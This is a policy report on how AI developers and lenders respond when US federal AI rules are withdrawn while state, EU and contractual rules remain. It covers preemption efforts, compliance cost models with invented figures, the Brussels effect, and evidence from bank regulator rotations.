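# How firms respond when one layer of AI rules is withdrawn and others remain

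## The layers of AI rules and what has been withdrawn

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States are subject to rules from Congress and federal agencies, the states, foreign governments, industry supervisors and business partners. Since January 2025 the federal government has withdrawn some of its own rules and tried to remove some of the states' rules, but most of the rest remain in force. Firms therefore have to decide how much of their old practice to keep when only some of the reasons for it are gone.

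A lender that uses AI to score loan applicants in all fifty states is subject to several layers of rules. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it to discriminate, and a regulation under that act requires it to give rejected applicants the specific reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the credit-bureau data its model uses, and the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. If the lender is a bank, its supervisors also examine how it builds and checks the model. Each state adds licensing and consumer-protection law, many add their own bans on credit discrimination, and a few, Colorado first among them, have passed statutes on automated decisions. If the lender has customers in the European Union, it is also subject to the EU's AI Act, which classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Its contracts with the investors who buy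 its loans and the company that supplies its scoring software add further terms.

A layer is a set of obligations from one source (federal, state, sectoral, foreign or contractual) that applies to a firm alongside others. The layers often forbid the same conduct, but different people enforce them. A federal agency can stop pursuing credit discrimination while a state attorney general, a rejected applicant or a loan buyer continues to pursue it.

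### Terms

Repeal, suspension, defeat in court, and an agency's announcement that it will no longer enforce a rule all count as withdrawal, but they leave firms in different legal positions. A rule that an agency has stopped enforcing, unlike a repealed one, is still law. A firm that breaks it faces look-back risk, the chance that a later government or a state will punish conduct that went unpoliced at the time. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, allows five years to sue, one year longer than a presidential term.

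Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and many states require employers to pay well above it. A federal ceiling stops states from going further. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an essay on the history of preemption, gives the example of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. In that act, Congress cut back federal control of air fares and routes and also barred the states from regulating them. States kept their laws on airport zoning, pilots' licenses and damaged luggage, so the ceiling covered a narrow area. Congress has also set a ceiling where there are already many federal rules, as with medical devices, where states may not add requirements that differ from the federal ones.

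Disparate impact is liability for a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. A scoring model that is not given an applicant's race can still create this liability, although a 2026 federal rule removed it from federal credit regulation. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of the recent fight over state law concerns these few companies, but much of the evidence about how firms behave comes from lenders, banks and websites.

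### Six responses

When one layer of rules is withdrawn and others remain, a firm can respond in several ways. It can keep the old standard, as some firms do through uniform compliance, which means applying the strictest rule they face anywhere to all customers. Persistence is the survival of a practice after the rule that prompted it is gone. Under split compliance, a firm follows each rule only where it applies, for example by testing its model for bias in the states that require it and dropping the tests elsewhere. A firm can also move to a more lenient regulator, as a lender does when it exchanges a set of state licenses for a national bank charter. Choosing the regulator, court or home jurisdiction likely to be most lenient is called forum-shopping. It is one kind of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that a lighter rule applies to much the same activity.

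The firm can also cut back to the least that the enforced rules still require, which is called minimum compliance or lowest-common-denominator compliance. It can contest the remaining rules by suing or lobbying. Or it can leave, and stop taking applications from a state whose rules cost more to follow than customers there bring in.

Firms combine these responses. For example, a lender may keep its bias tests everywhere while its trade association sues to overturn the state law that requires them. Motives are also hard to infer from conduct. A lender that keeps testing in all fifty states may be acting on principle, protecting itself against later enforcement over past conduct, or avoiding the expense of running two models.

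### The 2023 order and the failed moratorium

The first federal layer to be withdrawn was President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. It required companies training the largest models to report their plans and safety-test results to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply. The order was weaker for lenders, only encouraging the federal regulators of consumer credit and housing finance to have firms check their underwriting models for bias. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told agencies to find and undo measures taken under it that stood in the way of American AI leadership. The revocation ended the reporting duty for frontier developers. Lenders lost an indication of what their regulators might want next, but the credit statutes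 still applied to them.

Congress then considered removing the states' layer. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026) emphasizes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the ban went far beyond ordinary preemption, because it would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted with a federal rule. The fifty-state lender would have escaped Colorado's AI statute, but it would still have had a duty not to discriminate in every state, because the ban exempted generally applicable laws.

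Sponsors renamed the proposed federal ban on state AI laws a "temporary pause," cut it to five years and tied it to new federal broadband money. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans in Congress tried again in November through the annual defense bill, but that attempt also failed. *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity by the Numbers*, by Weaver and Cease, records that 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in November to oppose such a ban.

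### The December 2025 order, and why it could not displace state law

After losing in Congress, the administration acted by executive order. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It gave the attorney general 30 days to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose their remaining money from the federal broadband program. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants, including binding promises by states not to enforce their AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deception overrides state law.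 Two presidential advisers would draft a bill for Congress that spared state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own purchases of AI.

None of this repealed a state law, or could have. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause requires state laws to be consistent with the Constitution and federal statutes. An executive order is neither. It is an instruction from the president to the people who work for him, and they can carry it out only with powers they already have from the Constitution or Congress. The Justice Department therefore cannot sue a state for violating the order, and has to show that the state violated the Constitution or other federal law. Federal agencies can sometimes displace state law by regulation, but Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*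 that they can generally do so only where Congress has given them the authority. Each part of the order therefore depends on existing law.

The main legal argument the order proposes for the lawsuits is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that courts have drawn from Congress's power over trade between the states and that limits state laws burdening that trade. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws fail the test of *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, thinks this argument is unlikely to succeed. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws burdening interstate commerce generally stand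 unless they deliberately favor in-state businesses, and these AI laws treat developers from every state alike. Courts also prefer to leave policy judgments, such as weighing safety benefits against costs, to legislatures. Bullock thinks a state that exempted its own developers would probably lose.

The agency routes to preemption look even weaker. The FCC's power to preempt covers "telecommunications services" and "information services," and under existing precedent AI systems are neither. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a committed supporter of preemption, who called the attempt to stretch the statute an "exercise in futility." The FTC's theory is that a state law compels deception, which federal law forbids, if it makes a model adjust its truthful outputs, for instance to equalize approval rates between groups. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement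 along these lines. A policy statement cannot preempt state law by itself, though defendants could cite it in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Broadband money gives the administration more leverage. Congress put $42.45 billion into the broadband program in 2021, and estimates put the amount left for purposes other than building networks above $21 billion. It is uncertain whether the government may withhold this money over state AI laws. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a similar attempt to tie transportation grants to cooperation on immigration, ruling that the transportation department had exceeded its statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated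 the Constitution's Spending Clause. But delay alone can deter a state. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the held-up funds at about $20 billion. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) found that states were still waiting at the end of September to learn how they could use all of their money.

The rest of the order has been carried out unevenly. The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, by a memorandum to all staff. The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for the list of onerous laws, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the list had still not appeared when the Justice Department joined its first case against a state AI law in late April, a suit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The department's complaint did not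 raise interstate effects, the first legal ground listed in the order. In May, before any court ruled, Colorado replaced its statute with a lighter one. The legal theories remain largely untested, and it is hard to say how much the federal suit contributed to the change, because Colorado's governor had long disliked the original law.

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

The bill that the order had called for began as a legislative framework, published by the White House on March 20, 2026, which asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it combined a three-year limit on state regulation with new federal duties for frontier developers,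 covering transparency, critical safety incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The 2025 moratorium had never offered federal rules in exchange for state ones. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan attributed her decision to join him to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, as LawAI recounts. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

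The draft's three-year bar would have covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* listed lending among the operations it could affect. But on that wording, a law about how a lender uses a scoring model appears to fall outside the bar. It is less clear whether the bar would have covered a state requirement that a lender training its own model test it during training.

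On July 23 the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable law and state rules for businesses that deploy AI, so even a strict version would leave almost all the state rules that apply to the lender in place. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would set a minimum standard, so state laws more protective than the bill would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and the summary does not specify who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

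At the start of December 2026, no federal statute displaces state AI laws. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, and says the election could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state rules. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill must survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation. A firm planning for 2027 has little reason to expect state rules to disappear, and frontier developers have some reason to expect federal rules on top of them.

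### Europe's postponement

The European Union has also withdrawn a layer, but for a fixed period. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules, and in 2026 the Parliament and the member governments agreed on the dates. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, from December 2, 2027. They will apply to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery, from August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The act's prohibitions and its duties for makers of general-purpose models, which began to apply in 2025, remain in force. Firms that have begun preparing for the high-risk duties know when they will apply,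 whereas American lenders don't know when weakened federal enforcement might resume.

### One national standard or many

Supporters of a single standard start with the cost of compliance. Fifty legislatures can produce fifty sets of definitions, notices and deadlines, and a start-up has to read as many of them as a large company does. S&P Global cites a count of 145 AI-related state laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 131 that year, out of 1,134 bills. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the total depends heavily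 on the group's own assumptions about how much state law slows adoption.

There are better arguments for uniformity than that number. Training a frontier model is about as interstate as an activity can be, and Bullock, a critic of broad preemption, agrees that the federal government would ideally lead in regulating it. He also accepts that early rules for a young technology can become bad rules that are hard to change.

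Bullock's case for the states is largely historical. American cities first regulated electric power, and states took over from 1907. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress passed the Federal Power Act of 1935, which put interstate wholesale trade under federal regulation and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, when power traveled only a few miles. Bullock argues that Congress learns what to preempt from the states' experience, so a ban on state laws would remove that evidence and relieve the pressure on Congress to act. He admits that leaving room for state laws means some bad ones will take effect. In late 2025 he judged that the state AI laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers, but states have passed more since, including a broad Connecticut act that the governor signed despite CCIA's request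 for a veto.

A federal floor would fit this view but disappoint much of the industry, because firms would still have to check what every state requires. How much that matters depends on how firms respond to those requirements. Representatives Evans and Langworthy have complained that New York's law on frontier models makes the state a "de facto national regulator." That is true only if developers apply New York's rules nationwide. If they can cheaply follow New York's rules there and looser ones elsewhere, the law mainly affects New York, and the strongest complaint against state authority is much weaker.

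## What theory predicts a firm will do when one rule is lifted

Firms choose between following one strict standard everywhere and following a different standard in each place largely by comparing what each costs. Most theory about this choice concerns governments that add a strict rule. Much of it also applies when a government withdraws one, except that the firm already follows the practice the rule required and must decide whether to stop.

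### A model of the choice

Suppose a lender tests its scoring model for bias in all fifty states because a federal agency requires it, and the agency then stops enforcing the rule. A few strict states still require the tests. The lender can keep testing everywhere (uniform compliance), test only in the strict states (split compliance), or stop testing. This example and its numbers are invented.

Testing everywhere costs $3.0 million a year. Testing only in the strict states costs $1.2 million, plus $1.0 million to run two systems with separate procedures, records and training. If the lender drops the tests, the strict states can penalize it and rejected applicants there can sue, which adds $4.5 million a year in expected liability. Outside the strict states it faces only look-back risk, meaning that each year without tests carries a probability q of a later $5 million loss.

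| Response | Yearly cost | If q = 0.10 | If q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everywhere | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Test only in strict states | $2.2m + q × $5m | $2.7m | $3.45m |
| Drop the tests | $4.5m + q × $5m | $5.0m | $5.75m |

At a 10 percent chance of later punishment, splitting is cheapest. At 25 percent, the lender does better to keep testing everywhere. If q is the chance of later punishment, the two choices cost the same when 3.0 = 2.2 + 5q, which gives q = 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of testing everywhere minus the combined cost of testing in the strict states and running two systems, all divided by the look-back loss.

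Because there is a threshold, the size of a withdrawal is a poor guide to its effect. The lender changes nothing if weaker enforcement halves q from 0.50 to 0.25, but it stops testing in most of the country if q later falls from 0.17 to 0.15, because that drop crosses the threshold.

Look-back risk adds the same expected cost to splitting and to dropping, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. That choice depends on whether expected liability in the strict states exceeds the $2.2 million cost of splitting. If those states enforced so weakly that expected liability was only $1.5 million, dropping would be the cheapest response at both values of q. A federal withdrawal therefore leads to a complete cutback only if state enforcement is also weak.

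The break-even point also moves with the other costs:

- **Running two systems.** If this costs $0.3 million, because the lender already varies its products by state, the break-even q rises to 0.30. If it costs $1.8 million or more, testing everywhere wins even when q is zero.
- **The number of strict states.** If another large state adopts the rule and testing in the strict states rises to $1.8 million, the break-even q falls to 0.04.
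- **Contracts.** If investors pay $0.4 million a year more for loans from a lender that tests everywhere, the break-even q falls to 0.08.
- **Time.** A loss of $5 million that comes four years later is worth about $3.7 million today at 8 percent interest, which raises the break-even q to about 0.22.

The model can also include leaving the strict states, or obeying their rules while challenging them in court. The lender would rather leave than split if its profit in those states is below $2.2 million a year. At q = 0.10, a court victory that removed all state liability would let it drop the tests and cut its yearly cost from $2.7 million to $0.5 million. A lawsuit with a 30 percent chance of that result would save an expected $0.66 million in the first year alone.

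The hardest number to estimate is q. It depends on elections, the time limit for lawsuits, and evidence the lender may lack because it stopped testing. The manager who saves $0.3 million this year may also have left before the $5 million loss occurs, so a firm may behave as if q were lower than it is.

### Sunk costs and the value of waiting

The model treats each year separately, but a lender that stops testing loses trained staff and data that it would have to pay to rebuild. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that when a decision is expensive to reverse and the future is uncertain, the option to wait has value. A firm should act only if the gain covers both that value and the direct cost. As a result, firms may continue a practice after the conditions that led them to adopt it have gone.

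In another invented example, which leaves out interest, splitting saves the lender $0.3 million a year at q = 0.10. Separating its systems costs $0.4 million once, and restoring the tests everywhere would cost $0.6 million. The requirement has an even chance of returning after one year. If it does not, it stays lifted for four more years.

If the lender splits now, it pays $0.4 million and saves $0.3 million in the first year. After that it has a half chance of paying $0.6 million to rebuild and a half chance of saving another $1.2 million. The expected gain is $0.2 million, so splitting now is better than never splitting. If the lender waits a year, it can see whether the requirement returns and split only if it doesn't. That gives it a half chance of gaining $0.8 million, or $0.4 million on average, so waiting is better than splitting now. In this example, waiting is better whenever the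 chance that the requirement returns, multiplied by the combined cost of splitting and rebuilding, exceeds one year's saving, which means any chance above 30 percent.

A firm is most likely to keep a practice after the rule requiring it is lifted when the practice is expensive to rebuild, dropping it would save little each year, and the firm expects to learn soon whether the rule will return. It is less likely to keep a practice that it can stop and resume at little cost, such as an outside audit it buys each year.

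For a firm that has not yet built the practice, the same reasoning favors waiting. A new lender that would have to spend $2 million on a testing program has good reason to hold off until it knows whether the rule will return. Withdrawing one rule can therefore leave established firms testing while new firms hold off. Aryan Sharma, a law student, applies the idea to products in Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), arguing that firms may rationally delay deploying AI where they cannot predict the legal consequences of failure, but gives no figures on how many do.

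### Races to the bottom and to the top

Firms' choices also affect what governments do. In a race to the bottom, governments lower their standards to attract or keep firms. American corporate law is the usual example. A company can incorporate in Delaware, and so come under Delaware's corporate law, wherever it does business. Since 2024 some large companies have moved their legal home from Delaware to Texas or Nevada, which they regard as friendlier.

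In a race to the top, a strict jurisdiction leads others to raise their standards. The political scientist David Vogel described this happening with California's car-emission rules, and the pattern became known as the California effect. Manufacturers wanted to sell in California, and building one kind of car was cheaper than building two. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford described the European Union having a similar effect worldwide.

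Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) lists the conditions under which one jurisdiction's strict rules spread. The jurisdiction needs a large market, because firms will abandon a small one. It also needs the will to make strict rules and regulators with the skill and authority to enforce them. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as capital. Finally, firms must find it impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to keep different standards in different markets. Bradford calls such conduct non-divisible. In the lender's example, conduct is non-divisible when running two systems costs a lot.

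When these conditions hold, firms may follow the strict rule everywhere, even though no other government has adopted it. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. It becomes de jure when other governments write the rule into their own law, which can happen when firms that already comply lobby for it so that their local competitors bear the same cost. A lender that kept its tests after a federal withdrawal would have a similar reason to support state testing laws, although it might prefer to have no such laws and stop paying for tests.

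Bradford writes that firms have not fled strict rules in large numbers, as some feared, though some have left. Vogel, in *How Environmental Policies Can Promote Economic Growth*, notes that California grew faster than any other state from 2013 to 2016 despite its environmental rules. That is good evidence that strict rules and growth can coexist, but California has many other advantages, and we cannot tell from its total growth which firms left.

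The two races can happen at the same time because some rules depend on where the customer is and others on where the firm is. A lender cannot escape Colorado's lending rules by moving its headquarters to Texas if it still lends to people in Colorado. But it can gain from moving when a rule depends on its legal home or, as with some bank rules, its charter.

If the United States withdraws a federal rule, firms' responses depend largely on which states remain strict. California has more than a tenth of the country's people, and few national firms could leave that market. Colorado has less than 2 percent, so a firm that would redesign a product for California might run a separate version for Colorado or stop selling there.

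### How far AI meets the conditions

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) extends Bradford's theory and applies it to the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021. It divides the firm's decision into two steps. The firm first decides whether the EU market is worth keeping under the new rules. If it stays, it then decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too.

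In the second step, the firm compares the profits it could make outside the EU. If it sells the compliant product there, it earns what those customers will pay minus the variable cost of compliance, which grows with the number of customers. The fixed cost doesn't affect the comparison because the firm has already paid it to sell in Europe. If it sells a different product, it earns that product's revenue minus the cost of meeting local rules and maintaining two products. The firm sells the compliant product everywhere if the first profit is larger. The lender's example has the same structure, except that it leaves out all revenue but the contract with investors.

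The EU is a fairly large market for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate its share of the world market at 15 percent or more, and another estimate puts Europe's 2021 spending at $17 billion out of $85 billion worldwide. Large multinational firms dominate the industry. But the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market to be classed as high-risk, and many of those serve governments or regional markets.

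The cost of running two versions of a product depends on what the rule requires. Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for changes a firm has to make near the start of development. If a rule requires different training data, a firm that wants two versions may have to train two models, which is expensive. If a rule only requires a notice that the customer is talking to a chatbot, the firm can show it to some users and not others. Tesla, for example, reduced its driver-assistance functions in Europe through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

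A firm has more reason to keep a practice everywhere if its cost is mostly fixed, and more reason to drop it where the rule is lifted if the cost grows with the number of customers. Documentation costs little to reuse once a firm has written it, but human oversight needs more people as customers increase. If most of the invented lender's testing work were the same however many states it covered, so that testing everywhere cost $2.1 million instead of $3.0 million, it would keep testing everywhere even with no look-back risk.

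Siegmann and Anderljung expect Europe's AI Act to have a strong effect outside Europe on medical devices, whose makers usually sell one product worldwide and would have to repeat expensive studies for a second one. They think such an effect is also plausible for some general-purpose models but unlikely for credit scoring, because national rules differ and few companies offer credit checks across borders. This makes it less likely that the Act will keep American lenders testing after a federal withdrawal. It also suggests that lenders, which already adapt to local rules, will find it cheap to use different systems in different states. Nobody can check the forecast for credit scoring yet, because the Act's high-risk duties have not taken effect.

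Liability can complicate splitting. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a firm that finds a fault in its European product may have to fix it in America as well, because an American court could conclude that the firm had good reason to suspect the same fault there. The same applies to a lender that uses one model in all fifty states. Tests in the strict states may uncover a bias, and the lender cannot then plausibly claim ignorance of it elsewhere. If that raised its look-back loss from $5 million to $8 million, the break-even q would fall from 0.16 to 0.10. They add that the same fear could instead push firms to build separate products, so that a fault in one is not evidence of a fault in the other.

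Theories of uniform compliance also assume that one rule is the strictest and that meeting it satisfies the rest. Fritz and Giardini, who run a project that tracks digital regulation, compared 70 requirements across 11 AI rulebooks from around the world. They found that governments often impose different duties under the same principle. China and the EU both regulate fairness, but China adds content moderation and the EU adds human oversight.

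A firm can meet both of those duties at extra cost, but it cannot comply with rules that contradict each other. The Federal Trade Commission's deception theory could create such a conflict for a lender if a state required it to even out approval rates. No single standard would then satisfy both, and the lender would have to use different standards in different states, leave the state with the requirement, or go to court.

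### Arbitrage against fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies respond to each other. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tightens enforcement, for instance by applying its rules to conduct abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Companies that find the result too costly can withdraw from the market.

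When an agency announces that it will no longer enforce a rule, it is choosing to tolerate evasion. Firms that still comply then bear a cost that their competitors may not. Lancieri and colleagues expect firms to comply where evasion costs more than compliance, or where they fear that the government will escalate later. That fear has the same effect as look-back risk in the lender's example.

When several governments regulate, each faces a trade-off. If they keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, companies can practice regulatory arbitrage. If they close those gaps, companies must build separate products or give up some markets. This fragmentation protects each government's authority, but companies lose the economies of scale that make large models worthwhile. Common rules would reduce both problems, but governments have to agree on them. *AI regulation* (2025), which gives the full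 version of this argument, argues that clubs of countries with similar interests are most likely to agree.

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that Europe's AI rules will soon become a world standard. They mention that Apple moved its chargers to USB-C worldwide after an EU mandate, but Apple and Meta delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe. They argue that governments regard AI as too important to security and industrial policy to accept another government's rules. Their framework identifies the possible outcomes well, but they do not say how high the cost of a second product must be before a company switches from one response to another.

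American states face the same trade-off, but they cannot close their borders to one another's companies, and Congress can impose a common rule on all of them. A federal ceiling would end arbitrage between states and fragmentation within the area it covered, but it would leave nothing to replace a federal agency that stopped enforcing. A federal floor would limit arbitrage but leave some fragmentation.

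### Is overlap useful or wasteful?

The effect of a withdrawal also depends on whether the remaining layers can catch violations. The argument for overlapping enforcement is that one enforcer can act when another fails or stops trying. Suppose a federal agency and a state each have an independent 30 percent chance of catching a violation. Together they have a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If the agency withdraws, the chance falls to 30 percent instead of zero. The remaining protection is smaller if the state relied on the agency's investigations.

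Some evidence suggests that oversight by one agency affects conduct that another agency regulates. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) finds that publicly traded American firms with more fragmented regulation paid higher effective tax rates. This fits the idea that regulators outside the tax authority make tax avoidance harder, although the correlation could have other causes.

The best evidence on the cost of overlap comes from Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*. They collected the rules, proposed rules and notices published from 1994 to 2019 in the Federal Register, the federal government's daily journal, and sorted the text into 100 topics using a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. For each topic and year, they calculated each agency's share of the words. A topic's fragmentation is one minus the sum of the squared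 shares. It is zero if a single agency writes everything on the topic, and 0.375 if one agency writes 75 percent and another 25 percent. Nuclear materials and aviation inspection scored about 0.375, while freedom of information scored about 0.95.

They then measured how much of each company's annual report dealt with each topic, and used those shares as weights to calculate the fragmentation each company faced. The version published in 2025 covers 60,573 company-years. The analysis compares each company with itself over time and with others in its industry in the same year, and it controls for the amount of regulation to separate its effect from that of fragmentation.

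Companies facing greater fragmentation had worse results. In the working paper, an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, was followed by overhead costs about one cent higher per dollar of assets. Productivity fell by 3.2 percent of a standard deviation, and return on assets fell by about 5 percent of a standard deviation. These effects are modest for any one company. The companies also hired more people while their sales and assets grew more slowly. Each had about six fewer competitors on average, because fewer firms entered the industry and more left. In the published version, small firms were more likely to leave.

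Kalmenovitz and colleagues also asked whether the cost came from duplicate demands or conflicting ones. Agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other, so they compared companies whose main topics were covered mostly by joint documents against all other companies. The link with overhead costs was about a fifth weaker for the first group (a coefficient of 0.432 against 0.545). They conclude that inconsistency does more harm than repetition. The evidence is reasonable, though joint authorship probably reduces duplication as well.

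Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that companies under more fragmented regulation spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they could not tell which agency to press. Defenders of overlapping regulation can cite this as a safeguard against industry control of regulators. After the 2016 election, federal text on energy conservation fell by 61 percent and on endangered species by 26 percent, but regulation of both topics became more fragmented. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that the lead agencies lost funding and that the remaining oversight was spread across other agencies. A withdrawal can therefore leave companies with fewer rules but make them harder to reconcile.

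The study covers only federal agencies, and a federal agency and a state may conflict more sharply than two federal agencies. It measures costs to companies but not benefits to their customers, so it cannot show whether the overlap was worthwhile. It does suggest that removing a duplicate rule saves firms less than removing a contradictory one.

### Predictions that data could refute

If the cost model is right, firms with many customers in strict states should keep a practice more often after a federal withdrawal than firms with few or none. If both groups cut back equally, the model overstates the effect of the remaining state rules. Firms should also keep changes to training data or the model itself for longer, and in more places, than notices and other additions they can switch off by location. Lenders already vary their products by state, so they should keep a practice in some states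 and drop it in others more often than developers that sell one model nationwide.

Look-back risk implies that firms should cut back compliance less after an agency announces non-enforcement than after a repeal, since an unenforced rule is still law. They should also cut back less where the time limit for lawsuits runs past the next presidential election. If neither makes a difference, firms are probably ignoring look-back risk or judging it to be tiny.

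The theory of waiting predicts that established firms will keep a practice for some time after the rule requiring it is lifted, while new firms will not adopt it. The theory would be wrong if established firms dropped expensive, hard-to-rebuild programs within months even though the rule seemed likely to return. Firms should change regulators or legal homes mainly where a rule depends on the firm's location or charter, and rarely where it depends on the customer's location. A firm might keep testing everywhere even with no customers in strict states, no contract that requires the tests and little risk of being penalized later for stopping. If many firms did so even where the tests were expensive and easy to resume, costs and liability alone could not explain their conduct.

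## Natural experiments: financial firms that changed regulators

If the cost model is right, firms will look for a lighter regulator mainly when the rules they want to escape depend on their charter or legal home. American finance is a good place to check this because most banks can choose their supervisor, and Congress has sometimes moved financial firms to a different supervisor regardless of their wishes.

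A bank can get its charter, the license that brings it into existence, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is part of the Treasury, or from a state banking department. The Federal Reserve also supervises state banks that join the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state banks. Most of the rules are similar under every charter, but the examiners, the fees and some of the permitted activities differ. Changing charters usually takes 15 to 30 days, according to *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005), and a bank does not need its old chartering authority's permission.

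This freedom makes simple comparisons unreliable. If banks under state supervision have worse loans, lenient examiners may have allowed the bad lending, or risky banks may have sought out lenient examiners. A natural experiment helps separate these explanations. It is an event or rule outside firms' control that puts similar firms under different conditions, so researchers can compare them almost as if they had assigned the conditions at random.

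### Federal and state examiners in the same bank

A 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork created a natural experiment. Federal and state examiners had both been visiting state-chartered banks, and the law let them take turns, every 12 months for larger banks and every 18 months for smaller ones. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013 working paper, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014) used this rotation to compare the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Because the turns followed a fixed schedule, a federal examiner was no more likely than a state one to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

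Examiners summarize a bank's condition in a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether regulators approve its mergers. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades, and state examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. When a bank moved from a state to a federal examiner, its rating worsened on average by about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time. The gap was widest in ratings of management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

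Both sets of examiners applied the same written standards. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to state examiners' smaller budgets and staffs and to their concern for the local economy, since they were more lenient where unemployment was high. The researchers found no support for the claim that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry.

Under federal examiners, the banks also held more capital, reported more overdue loans and made lower profits. The increase in overdue loans probably reflects stricter accounting more than worse lending. Each extra quarter of federal oversight changed these measures by only 3 to 5 percent of their usual variation within a bank, and lending growth did not change.

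Some of the changes began before the federal examiners arrived, as banks prepared their accounts for the stricter examination. The theory of waiting would predict this, because a bank in its state year knows that a federal examiner will be back within about 18 months and so has little reason to dismantle anything expensive. The experiment therefore probably understates what banks would do if federal examiners left permanently.

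The rotation covered only banks with one of the two best ratings at their last examination, and excluded the largest banks. Agarwal and colleagues also found more bank failures in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, but those states may also differ in other ways. In *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), Correia, Luck and Verner use the same rotation schedule to study strict supervision early in the 2007–09 financial crisis, and their checks support treating the choice of examiner as nearly random.

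### Banks that choose to switch

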